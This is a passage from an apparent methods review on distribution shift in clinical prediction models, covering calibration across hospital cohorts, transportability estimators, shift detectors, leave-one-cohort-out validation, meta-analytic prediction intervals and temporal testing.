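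The two shifts also give a bound on a model's error in the target: the source error plus a multiple of each shift, where the multiples depend on how sharply the predictions and the loss can change. In an experiment on 180 families of enzymes, a network was trained to predict heat stability in the 60 families with the lowest error in a preliminary fit, then tested on the other 120. The bound was usually a little above the actual error, and conditional shift contributed heavily to it. Choosing the easiest families as the source probably widened the gap. On an image benchmark that mixes photographs with drawings, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

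### Distance and calibration in six hospitals

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested whether the distance between cohorts predicts how well a model stays calibrated. The patients had surgery at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They were divided into two treatment groups, surgery alone and surgery with chemotherapy, with five cohorts in each.

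| Hospital | Surgery alone: patients | Recurrence-free at 5 years | With chemotherapy: patients | Recurrence-free at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 157 | 22% | 388 | 30% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 225 | 54% | 308 | 60% |
| Yokohama | 117 | 24% | 70 | 10% |
| Graz | 165 | 62% | 109 | 53% |
| Rotterdam | 1,058 | 25% | – | – |
| Clermont-Ferrand | – | – | 648 | 49% |

Three kinds of survival model were trained in each cohort to predict recurrence within five years from seven covariates, such as the number and size of the liver tumours. Each model was then tested in the other four cohorts of the same treatment group. The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) measures calibration as the average absolute difference between the predicted risk and the observed frequency among patients with that prediction. A's model has an ICI of 0 in B and 0.12 in C.

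The distance between two cohorts was the joint KL divergence over the seven covariates and the outcome. Each cohort's density was estimated by placing a small bell curve on every patient and adding the curves up. Models were better calibrated in more similar cohorts. The rank correlation between KL and the calibration index (lower is better) was 0.614 for surgery alone and 0.738 with chemotherapy. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs of cohorts in the same order. The Johns Hopkins model for surgery alone had an index below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz, so an external validation in Rotterdam alone would have made it look widely usable.

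The p-values of 0.004 and below 0.001 overstate the evidence for a general relationship. They fit a formula for 20 independent pairs, but the 20 pairs in each group come from only five cohorts, and each cohort appears in eight of them. A test that shuffled the five cohort labels would have 120 possible arrangements, so it could not give a p-value below about 0.008. The surgery-alone cohorts also fall into two clusters, three with about 22–25% of patients free of recurrence and two with 54–62%. Much of the correlation may reflect whether a model was tested in the same cluster it was trained in. The chemotherapy group is not a separate replication, since four of its five hospitals are also in the surgery-alone group.

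The density estimate is also a problem, because eight dimensions are a lot for cohorts as small as 70 patients. In the Graz cohorts, no patient had cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, whereas 5% to 35% of patients elsewhere did. Without smoothing, the KL divergence from any other cohort to Graz would therefore be infinite. The bell curves used in the density estimate make it finite by assigning some probability to kinds of patients that Graz never recorded, so the width of the curves partly determines the result. This affects every comparison with Graz as the target, including the one with Johns Hopkins.

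The relationship can also reverse, as it does in the running example. Joint KL is larger from A to B (0.33) than from A to C (0.05), but the calibration index is lower in B (0) than in C (0.12). A reversal is less likely in the liver data because conditional shift seems to be large there. Recurrence-free survival differs by 40 percentage points between Johns Hopkins and Graz, and the calibration index of nearly 0.35 suggests that the covariates explained little of that difference.

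### Choosing a model by its outcome rate

Bertsimas and colleagues also tried a simpler distance, the difference in five-year recurrence-free survival between two cohorts. Its correlation with the calibration index was 0.803 for surgery alone and 0.737 with chemotherapy, so this single figure did at least about as well as KL over eight variables. In every surgery-alone cohort, the model from the cohort with the closest survival rate was the best or second-best calibrated. They suggest that clinicians who can neither recalibrate a model nor develop their own could choose among published models this way.

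Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the calibration index cannot be smaller than the gap between a model's average prediction and the actual outcome rate. If the covariates explain little of the difference in outcome rates between hospitals, a model predicts roughly the rate of its training hospital everywhere, so the gap is roughly the difference in rates. When the covariates do explain the difference, the rule can fail. Prevalence in A is 16 points from B's and 12 from C's, so by this rule A's model is less suitable for B than for C, although it is calibrated in B and not in C. The rule also requires the target's five-year outcome rate. Anyone who has that rate can also adjust a model's average prediction to match it, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

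A well-calibrated model can still be of little use. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%. Bertsimas and colleagues evaluated it with decision curve analysis, which weighs patients treated correctly against patients treated needlessly, and found it barely better than treating everybody. At Johns Hopkins, the Yokohama and Rotterdam models predicted risks from about 30% to 90% and outperformed treating everybody and treating nobody over a useful range of thresholds.

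### Estimating performance before outcomes are known

Until five years have passed, a hospital has only covariates for its own patients and must rely on the source population for five-year outcomes. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows how to estimate a model's performance in the target population from these data. The analyst derives importance weights from a classifier that separates the two cohorts, then takes the weighted average of the model's loss on source cases not used to train it. With A as the source and B as the target, the weights are 0.5 for mild cases and 3 for severe ones. The estimated Brier score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.186, which equals the true score in B.

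The method also works for a misspecified model, because it reweights the errors the model makes. But it assumes that every kind of target case can occur in the source and that P(Y|X) is the same in both populations. From A to C all the weights are 1, so the estimate stays at 0.122 although the true score is 0.186. If the target also differs in treatment policy, analysts can weight for treatment as well. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show that this requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

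Without outcomes from the target population, analysts cannot test whether P(Y|X) is the same in both populations. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, therefore propose recalculating the estimate under a range of assumed differences in P(Y|X). For a yes/no outcome, the simplest version multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same chosen factor for every kind of patient. If the odds in C were twice those in A, the estimated Brier score would be 0.174, and at 2.3 times it would be 0.188, close to the true value. The analyst can see from this how much the conclusion depends on the factor, but not which factor is right.

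Hospitals often cannot share individual records. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover estimate a model's performance on an external population by weighting the source cases to match that population's summary statistics. They tested this on models for complications of ulcerative colitis and for stroke in women with an irregular heartbeat, and the estimates were nearly always much closer to the actual external performance than the internal results were. In a larger benchmark by El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025), *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, 95% of the AUC estimates were within 0.03 of the true value. That error is small compared with the falls of 0.05 to 0.1 that Shi and colleagues describe for kidney-injury models.

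Reweighting can be worse than doing nothing if the change comes from faulty data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. They increased the share of inactive users in one scenario, simulated a database fault that set half of all users' recorded activity to zero in another, and did both in a third.

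| Average error in estimated F1 | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting treats users with zero recorded activity as inactive and therefore likely to leave, but after the recording fault many of them are as active as ever. The optimal transport method assumes instead that the inputs have changed while the users themselves have not. It is accurate for the fault but very inaccurate when behaviour changes. Neither method helps when a fault and a change in behaviour occur together. An analyst therefore has to find out what caused a shift before choosing an estimator.

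### Estimating the worst case

A developer may not even have covariates from the places where a model will be deployed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate a model's worst-case loss from existing data. The user specifies which variables may shift in distribution and which must stay fixed, then chooses a proportion of cases, such as a third. The method predicts the model's loss for each case from these variables and selects the third with the highest predicted loss, while keeping the distribution of the fixed variables the same as in the full sample. The worst-case estimate is the average loss in that group, after a statistical correction for errors in the predicted losses.

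If severity may shift and nothing is fixed, the worst third of Population A includes all the severe cases. They make up 60% of that third, so it has the same composition as B and a Brier score of 0.186. If severity is fixed and the outcome may shift, the worst half of the mild cases includes everyone with mild disease who had the outcome, so the risk in that half is 20% rather than 10%. Severe cases score 0.25 whether or not they have the outcome, so the overall score is again 0.186, the same as in C. Users can therefore anticipate either kind of shift with this method if they pick the right variables and a suitable proportion.

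Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method for estimating worst-case accuracy on a sepsis model trained at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain lab test for 11% of emergency patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, the rate was 23%. They let test ordering shift and held demographics and sepsis status fixed. The worst-case group with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the sample, and the model's estimated accuracy in that group was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

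This is encouraging, but it is one comparison, and Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the proportion. A real shift need not be as bad as the worst case, so a close match is partly luck. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because a model that never predicted sepsis would be right for about 98% of these patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that the method can only vary how often recorded events happen. Data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where patients undergo things that never happen in an emergency department. For very small proportions, the method may underestimate the worst case unless the dataset is large.

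### Alarms for harmful shift

Many shifts do no harm, so a hospital that calculates a distance for each new batch of patients once a model is in use, and raises an alarm when the distance grows, could often do so needlessly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* treats a shift as harmful only if it causes an excessive rise in the model's average loss. That rise is hard to detect when outcomes are unknown.

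One family of detectors relies on disagreement between models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one such detector, Detectron, which trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the new, unlabelled cases. If the second model disagrees much more often on these cases than it could on source cases, Detectron flags the shift as harmful. The reasoning is that the source data constrain predictions more tightly for familiar cases than for unfamiliar ones.

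Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt this idea to prior-fitted networks. Developers train such a network in advance on millions of synthetic tables, and it then takes a whole training set as input and makes predictions without any further fitting. The detector, CALD, works in four steps:

1. Set aside some source cases with known outcomes as an "anchor".
2. Take a batch of new cases and record the network's predictions for them.
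3. Briefly retrain the last part of the network to be right on the anchor and to contradict its own predictions on the batch, then record its loss on the anchor.
4. Compare that loss with the losses from many batches of ordinary source cases, and raise an alarm if it is among the lowest 5%.

When the new cases resemble the source, contradicting the predictions for them also damages the predictions for the anchor, so the loss stays high. A low loss is therefore a warning sign that the new cases are unfamiliar, since the network could change its predictions for them with little effect on the anchor.

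Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 other detectors. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. Averaging their results over each set of seven gives these figures for CALD and three of its competitors:

| Detector | Correct alarms, harmful shifts | Correct silence, benign shifts |
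|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Network's confidence in its predictions | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD detects nearly every harmful shift because it flags nearly every shift, harmful or not. On the Adult income data, it raised an alarm every time, even though the network was 9.4 points more accurate on the new cases. CALD with TabICL best balances detecting harmful shifts against avoiding false alarms, but it is only modestly better than monitoring the network's confidence, and it still raises false alarms on more than 40% of benign batches. On the bank marketing and diabetes readmission data, both versions of CALD had false alarm rates of at least 92%. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned one setting for each dataset using known shifted cases, which a hospital would not have, though they report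 similar average detection with a fixed setting.

A shift detector that doesn't use outcomes provably cannot be perfect. A shift is harmful if more cases now fall where the model makes mistakes, but without outcomes the detector cannot identify where those mistakes are, and it also responds to shifts elsewhere.

Defining harm by accuracy can also misclassify shifts. If a hospital flags all severe cases, accuracy is 82% in A, 66% in B and 78% in C. The shift to B would count as harmful, although every predicted risk there is correct and retraining would change nothing. In C, the predicted risks are 10 to 20 points too low, yet the shift would count as benign. Nguyen and colleagues put conditional shift outside CALD's scope, and a detector that uses only covariates could not raise a justified alarm in C, because the covariates have the same distribution there as in A.

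## Measuring robustness across several cohorts

External validation tests a finished model on a cohort that was not used to build it. A good result may mean only that the new cohort resembles the old one, as Bertsimas and colleagues found with their liver-surgery patients. Researchers who have several cohorts can test the model in each and measure how much the results vary.

### Two ways to use the same cohorts

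To build a cross-cohort matrix, researchers train a model on one cohort, test it on each of the others, and repeat this with every cohort as the training set. In leave-one-cohort-out validation, also called internal-external cross-validation, they train on all cohorts but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each cohort has been left out once.

The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for both designs on populations A, B and C. Each model uses severity alone and learns the true risks in its training data. The last row assumes cohorts of equal size. Brackets mark tests of a model on its own training population.

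| Trained on | Tested in A | Tested in B | Tested in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.122) | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| B | 0.122 | (0.186) | 0.186 |
| C | 0.138 | 0.214 | (0.170) |
| The other two, pooled | 0.126 | 0.193 | 0.186 |

The scores are easiest to interpret down a column, where every model is tested on the same patients. In C, the models from A and B score 0.016 worse than C's own model. Across a row, the scores also reflect how hard each cohort is to predict, so the equal scores of A's model in B and C do not mean its predictions are equally good there.

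The matrix estimates how well a model from one place works in another, which a hospital needs to know before adopting a model from a single centre. It can also reveal groups of similar cohorts. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods*, Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015) resample the patients in each cohort to estimate how much the scores vary by chance, then cluster cohorts whose rows and columns are similar. They recommend comparing algorithms within clusters, because if different predictors matter in two regions, even a good algorithm trained in one will predict badly in the other. But if a model has to work in both regions, the scores between clusters matter most.

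Trippa and colleagues leave out the bracketed diagonal because quirks of a dataset can inflate a model's score on other data from the same source. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers matched the images with and without fractures on patient characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on details such as the scanner model, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

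Leave-one-cohort-out validation estimates how well a model trained on all the available cohorts would perform on a new one. This is usually closer to what developers want to know, and each model has more training data. Six cohorts yield six scores, compared with the matrix's 30 off-diagonal scores. *Cross-cohort gut microbiome associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma* uses both designs to test whether gut bacteria predict how patients respond to immunotherapy.

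*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* cautions that neither design covers settings unlike the cohorts at hand. The choice of test cohorts also affects what the result means. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) ranks 206 hospitals by how far their average stay in intensive care is from the overall mean. It tests models in the 20 most unusual hospitals and trains them in the next ten. This is a deliberate stress test, so the result does not estimate average performance across hospitals.

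### Keeping the held-out cohort out

The full leave-one-cohort-out procedure has six steps:

1. Define the outcome and the candidate covariates in the same way in every cohort.
2. Set one cohort aside.
3. Using only the other cohorts, carry out every step that learns from data: filling in missing values, scaling, choosing predictors, tuning and fitting.
4. Apply the resulting model to the cohort set aside, and record its performance with standard errors.
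5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other cohorts, starting from scratch each time.
6. Summarise the results, then refit the model on all the cohorts.

The last step follows *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide that recommends fitting the final model to data from all patients. The scores therefore apply to the model-building procedure, and the final model has still not been tested on outside data.

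Information leaks if any part of step 3 uses the held-out cohort. Suppose developers rank thousands of genes by how strongly each is associated with the outcome in all six cohorts, keep the top 20, and only then start leaving cohorts out. Some genes were kept because they happened to track the outcome in the cohort now used for testing. Refitting the coefficients without that cohort does not remove the advantage, because its outcomes have already influenced the choice of genes.

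Tuning a model on the held-out cohort leaks information in the same way. If 20 versions of a model all had a true AUC of 0.75 in that cohort, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard error of 0.02, the best version would appear to have an AUC of about 0.79. The inflation is smaller in practice because the versions are tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated. Tuning by a second round of leave-one-cohort-out validation within the training cohorts avoids this problem.

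Covariates from the test hospital can leak into training even when its outcomes are held out. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure in five hospitals, leaving out one at a time. It fits the model that fills in missing values on training data from the other four, which keeps the left-out hospital's covariates out of that model. Some methods for handling covariate shift deliberately use the target's covariates, so a fair comparison has to state which methods had access to them.

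Some methods use the left-out cohorts to choose the predictors. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, describe a form of stepwise selection that favours predictors whose performance holds up across left-out clusters. This may produce a more robust model, but testing it fairly requires a further cohort, because the scores on the left-out clusters were used to choose the predictors. Researchers can also leak information by splitting the data repeatedly until the results look good, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns against.

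### What to record in each cohort

Discrimination, calibration and usefulness for decisions can change independently, so each needs its own measure. These are the results for A's model:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Observed ÷ predicted events | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
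| Net benefit, treating at 15% risk | 0.082 | 0.247 | 0.129 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 0.035 | 0.224 | 0.176 |

The calibration intercept is the amount to add to every prediction, on the log-odds scale, to make the average prediction match the outcome rate. A positive value means the model underestimates risk. The calibration slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In C the slope is close to 1 but the intercept is positive, so the predictions from A's model have the right spread but are too low throughout.

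Net benefit measures whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. It is the share of people whom the model correctly flags, minus a penalty for those it flags needlessly:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the risk at which clinicians would treat. At a threshold of 15%, they accept 17 needless treatments for every 3 useful ones, so the harm of a false positive is 3/17 of the benefit of a true positive. The model is better than treating everyone in A and B but worse in C, because it predicts a 10% risk for mild cases there when their actual risk is 20%, high enough that they should be treated. The AUC is only 0.03 lower in C than in A.

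Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If a cancer model's probabilities were all divided by 100, no patient would seem to need major surgery, yet the AUC would be unchanged. They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome. They advise against accuracy and the F1 score because both got worse when they recalibrated a model for ovarian tumours, even though its probabilities became more accurate.

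A miscalibrated model can still be useful. In 894 women, the ovarian model had an AUC of 0.91 and a calibration intercept of 0.81, about the same as A's model in C. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit was 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 for performing major surgery on everyone.

Calibration usually varies more than discrimination between places and over time, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. One of its examples is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, applied to 317,292 British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overprediction.

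Better discrimination does not guarantee better calibration. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study that combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the combination on a database left out of training. Discrimination improved there, but calibration was still poor.

### Summarising results across cohorts

Suppose six cohorts give AUCs of 0.69, 0.71, 0.75, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.02. The mean is 0.75 and the worst is 0.69. If the AUC in the source was 0.80, the gap between source and target is 0.05 on average and 0.11 at most.

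The worst result matters to anyone who wants a guarantee for every site, but it partly depends on chance. If all six cohorts had a true AUC of 0.75, the lowest estimate would still be about 0.72 on average. The worst result tends to fall as researchers add cohorts, so comparing methods by their worst result is fair only if they are tested on the same cohorts.

A random-effects meta-analysis separates chance variation from real differences between cohorts. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard model, in which each cohort has its own true AUC. These true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and each estimate is the cohort's true value plus a chance error. In the example, the six estimates have a variance of 0.00188. Chance accounts for 0.02² = 0.0004 of this, which leaves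 about 0.0015 for real differences. The between-cohort standard deviation, τ, is therefore about 0.04. The standard error of the mean AUC is √(0.00188/6), or 0.018.

These figures give two intervals:

- The 95% confidence interval for the average AUC is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.018, or about 0.71 to 0.79.
- The 95% prediction interval for the true AUC in a new, similar cohort is 0.75 ± 2.78 × √(0.04² + 0.018²), or about 0.63 to 0.87.

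The multiplier 2.78 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (two fewer than the number of cohorts), which allows for some of the uncertainty in τ. Snell and colleagues recommend a t-distribution for the confidence interval too, which would widen it to about 0.70 to 0.80. Adding cohorts would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but if τ really is 0.04, the prediction interval would narrow only to about 0.67 to 0.83, because the true AUC varies between cohorts. A hospital that wants to know what to expect locally needs the prediction interval. On these figures, about one new cohort in six would have a true AUC below 0.70.

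Analysts usually do this calculation on the logit scale, replacing each AUC with log[AUC / (1 − AUC)] and converting the results back at the end. Snell and colleagues simulated 1,000 very large studies at a time and found that true AUCs were often skewed across studies, especially when the effects of predictors varied a lot. The logit transformation made their distribution much closer to normal. It also keeps the prediction interval below 1, the highest possible AUC. With a mean of 0.90 and the same spread, the untransformed interval would end at 1.02. In the six-cohort example, the logit scale gives a prediction interval of about 0.62 to 0.85. Snell and colleagues recommend the logarithm for the ratio of predicted to observed events, while the calibration intercept and slope usually need no transformation.

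The table below shows real models whose average performance hides large differences between cohorts. The first two rows come from *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016), and the others from *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

| Model and test data | Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval |
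|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis, 12 studies | Observed ÷ predicted cases | 0.98 | 0.37–2.63 |
| QRISK2 (heart disease and stroke), 364 general practices | C-index | 0.83 | 0.76–0.88 |
| COVID-19 deaths in hospital, 24 cohorts | AUC | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
| COVID-19 deaths in hospital, 24 cohorts | Observed ÷ predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| COVID-19 deaths in hospital, 24 cohorts | Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |

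On average, the thrombosis model predicts almost exactly the right number of cases, but in a new population the true number could be anywhere from about a third of the prediction to more than two and a half times it. Even the top of the interval for the COVID-19 model's slope is far below 1, so its predictions are likely to be too extreme almost everywhere. The same correction might therefore help at many sites.

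With few cohorts, the prediction interval is unreliable. In the six-cohort example, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.02 to 0.10. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. With seven studies and large real differences between them, at least half of the intervals from the usual formula covered 98% or more of the true effects, but a minority were much too narrow, which lowered the average coverage to 80–90%. The simulations concern treatment effects, but Mátrai and colleagues expect the same pattern for other measures. Because of this unreliability, *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* uses a Bayesian meta-analysis, although with few cohorts its result can depend heavily on the prior assumptions about τ.

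The standard formula treats scores as independent, but in leave-one-cohort-out testing any two of the models share most of their training data. Many papers skip this calculation and report only the spread of the scores. *Saga* (2026), a system that predicts the course of cancer from several kinds of patient data, has a mean leave-one-centre-out AUC of 0.849 for disease progression, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres. A standard deviation of raw scores is useful, but it includes chance error and is not a prediction interval.

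### The gap or the level

Robustness can mean a small drop in performance from source to target or good performance in the target, and the two can favour different models. A drop shows that something has changed. In *Beyond AUC*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) advise treating it as a reason to compare the cohorts' patients, measurements, treatments, outcome definitions and missing data, rather than as proof that the model has failed.

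The gap is a poor goal for developers, however, because they can easily reduce it without improving performance in the target population. A model that predicts 18% for everyone has an AUC of 0.5 in every population and therefore no gap. A training method can also narrow the gap just by making the model worse in the source population. Patients in the target population are better served by a model whose AUC falls from 0.85 in the source to 0.78 in the target than by one whose AUC is 0.70 in both, if the two models are equally well calibrated.

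A model's scores are hard to compare between populations because the best attainable score differs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in which the models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 in cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. They also cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median in the new data to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore arose because the new patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and so harder to rank by risk.

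Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting groups to have the same mix of covariates before comparing them. As with DISDE, this removes the whole gap for A's model in B and none of it in C. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the data are a biased sample of the population, neither weighted nor ordinary comparisons are reliable unless analysts make explicit assumptions about how the sample was selected.

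The most useful comparison is between models evaluated on the same target cohort. A model trained on that cohort provides a benchmark for what is attainable there, if the cohort is large enough to train a good one. Another model's advantage over this local model can also be expressed as the number of extra local patients needed to improve the local model by the same amount.

### Testing forward in time

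A model makes its predictions after its training data were collected, so a realistic test should train on earlier data and test on later data. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, do this with a framework called EMDOT. They pick a date, train a model on data available up to then, and test it on held-out patients from the latest period in that data and on all patients from each later period. Then they move the date forward and repeat. The results show how well a model performs when it is new and how its performance changes over time.

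The EMDOT study used six sources of medical data, including cancer registries, intensive-care records and chest X-rays. In several datasets, random splits that mix patients from all years overestimated how well models would perform after deployment. The study also compared training on all past data with training on only the last four periods. Using all the data was often best, but recent data did better in some datasets. To separate the effect of recency from that of sample size, the study also trained models on a subset of the full history that was the same size as the recent window.

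*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues against a single split by time when developing a model. Training on the older period gives a model that may be out of date, while training on the newer period leaves only historical patients to test it on. EMDOT largely avoids this problem because it repeats the test at many dates, and developers can still train the final model on all the data. When outcomes take years to observe, the training data must also stop early enough for those outcomes to be known, since nobody knows in 2005 whether a patient diagnosed that year will survive for five years.

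Forward testing can reveal both gradual and sudden changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury built from 2003 data at US veterans' hospitals. The models' AUC stayed near 0.75 up to 2012, but they increasingly overestimated risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Zhou and colleagues note that in another hospital dataset, the AUC of models that predict deaths dropped suddenly when the record system changed in 2008. A model can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it later. If doctors act on its warnings and prevent deaths among high-risk patients, it will appear to overestimate risk.

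### Whether a model can ever be called validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One external validation shows only how a model performs in one setting at one time. They reject common rules such as calling a model valid if its AUC exceeds 0.7 in new data, and they question journals that require an external validation in every paper about a new model. Such a requirement encourages researchers to report whichever single test went well. Even good results from dozens of varied sites would not guarantee good performance at another.

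Researchers disagree about when to hold data back. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls it wasteful to reserve a cohort for external validation during development, and recommends using all the data with leave-one-cohort-out validation. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* also favors that design over a single external test, but acknowledges that it lacks the independence of an outside evaluation because the model's developers usually run it themselves.

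Leave-one-cohort-out validation estimates how much performance varies across cohorts, and an independent study can then check the final model in a place that intends to use it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a study needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. Listing where a model has worked, with a prediction interval, is more informative than calling it "validated".

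### How rarely anyone tests externally

Most published models have had no external test at all. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of AI models for chronic kidney disease:

| Strongest test reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| No clear held-out or external test | 136 |
| Held-out part of the same cohort | 12 |
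| Other regions or institutions | 17 |
| Independent cohort or dataset | 4 |
| Later time period | 0 |

Only 21 studies (12%) tested a model externally, and only 12 assessed calibration. External tests were more common in studies that predicted future outcomes in patients. Performance often fell in external tests. One model's C-index was 0.903 internally and 0.851 externally, and another's AUC dropped from 0.93 to 0.85. The review searched a single database and includes many exercises on small public datasets.

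Other surveys found similar gaps. Zhou and colleagues report that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health accounted for time in their evaluations. Even studies devoted to external validation often omit calibration. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 such studies from 2010, of which 68% did not report calibration and 46% had fewer than 100 events.

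## More cohorts, worst-case training and pretrained models

Developers often have to finish a model before they have any data from the place that will use it. They can still decide how to combine the source cohorts, what training should minimise and which type of model to fit.

### Pooling records or averaging models

A developer with several cohorts can pool all the records and fit one model, or fit one model per cohort and average the models' predictions, which is called ensembling.

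If the cohorts differ only by covariate shift, pooling the data makes better use of it than averaging separate estimates. Suppose populations A and B each supply 1,000 patients. A has 200 severe cases and B has 600, and the risk for a severe case is 50% in both. Pooling estimates this risk from all 800 cases. Averaging gives A's estimate the same weight as B's, although A's comes from a third as many cases, so the result is only as precise as one from 600 cases.

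*Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares the two approaches for ridge regression, a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients. It assumes that all cohorts share the same linear relation between covariates and outcome and differ only in their average covariate values. Pooling has lower expected error than ensembling in large samples if the true coefficients are random draws centred on zero and every model has the best possible penalty.

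The reason is easiest to see without a penalty. The avoidable error of ordinary least squares with p covariates and n patients is roughly proportional to p/(n − p). A model fitted to half of the patients has an error of p/(n/2 − p), and averaging two such models halves this to p/(n − 2p). The error from averaging is therefore larger than the error from pooling by a factor of

(n − p) / (n − 2p)

With 1,000 patients, the factor is 1.125 for 100 covariates and 3 for 400. The formula applies only when each half has more patients than covariates.

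Ramchandran and Mukherjee also simulated two cohorts of 1,000 patients each, with between 250 and 6,000 covariates. With penalties chosen by cross-validation, averaging the two cohorts' models always gave a larger error than pooling the data, by a factor of 1.06 to 1.62. Without a penalty, averaging did much better when the number of covariates was close to 2,000, the total number of patients. There the pooled model has just enough coefficients to fit every training outcome exactly, which makes them erratic. The single-cohort models have more covariates than patients, so many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the standard solution is the smallest set. This works like a penalty, so a developer can get the same stability by pooling the data and adding a ridge penalty.

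Splitting the patients at random gave the same results as splitting them by cohort, so in this setting fitting a separate model to each cohort has no special benefit and only leaves each model with less data.

The theory does not cover conditional shift, which caused most of the loss in WhyShift's five moves between places. If risks differ between cohorts, pooling lets the largest cohort dominate. In the example above, suppose the true risk for severe cases varies between cohorts with a standard deviation of τ. As estimates of the typical risk across cohorts, the two methods have these variances:

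pooling: 0.625τ² + 0.25/800

averaging: 0.5τ² + 0.25/600

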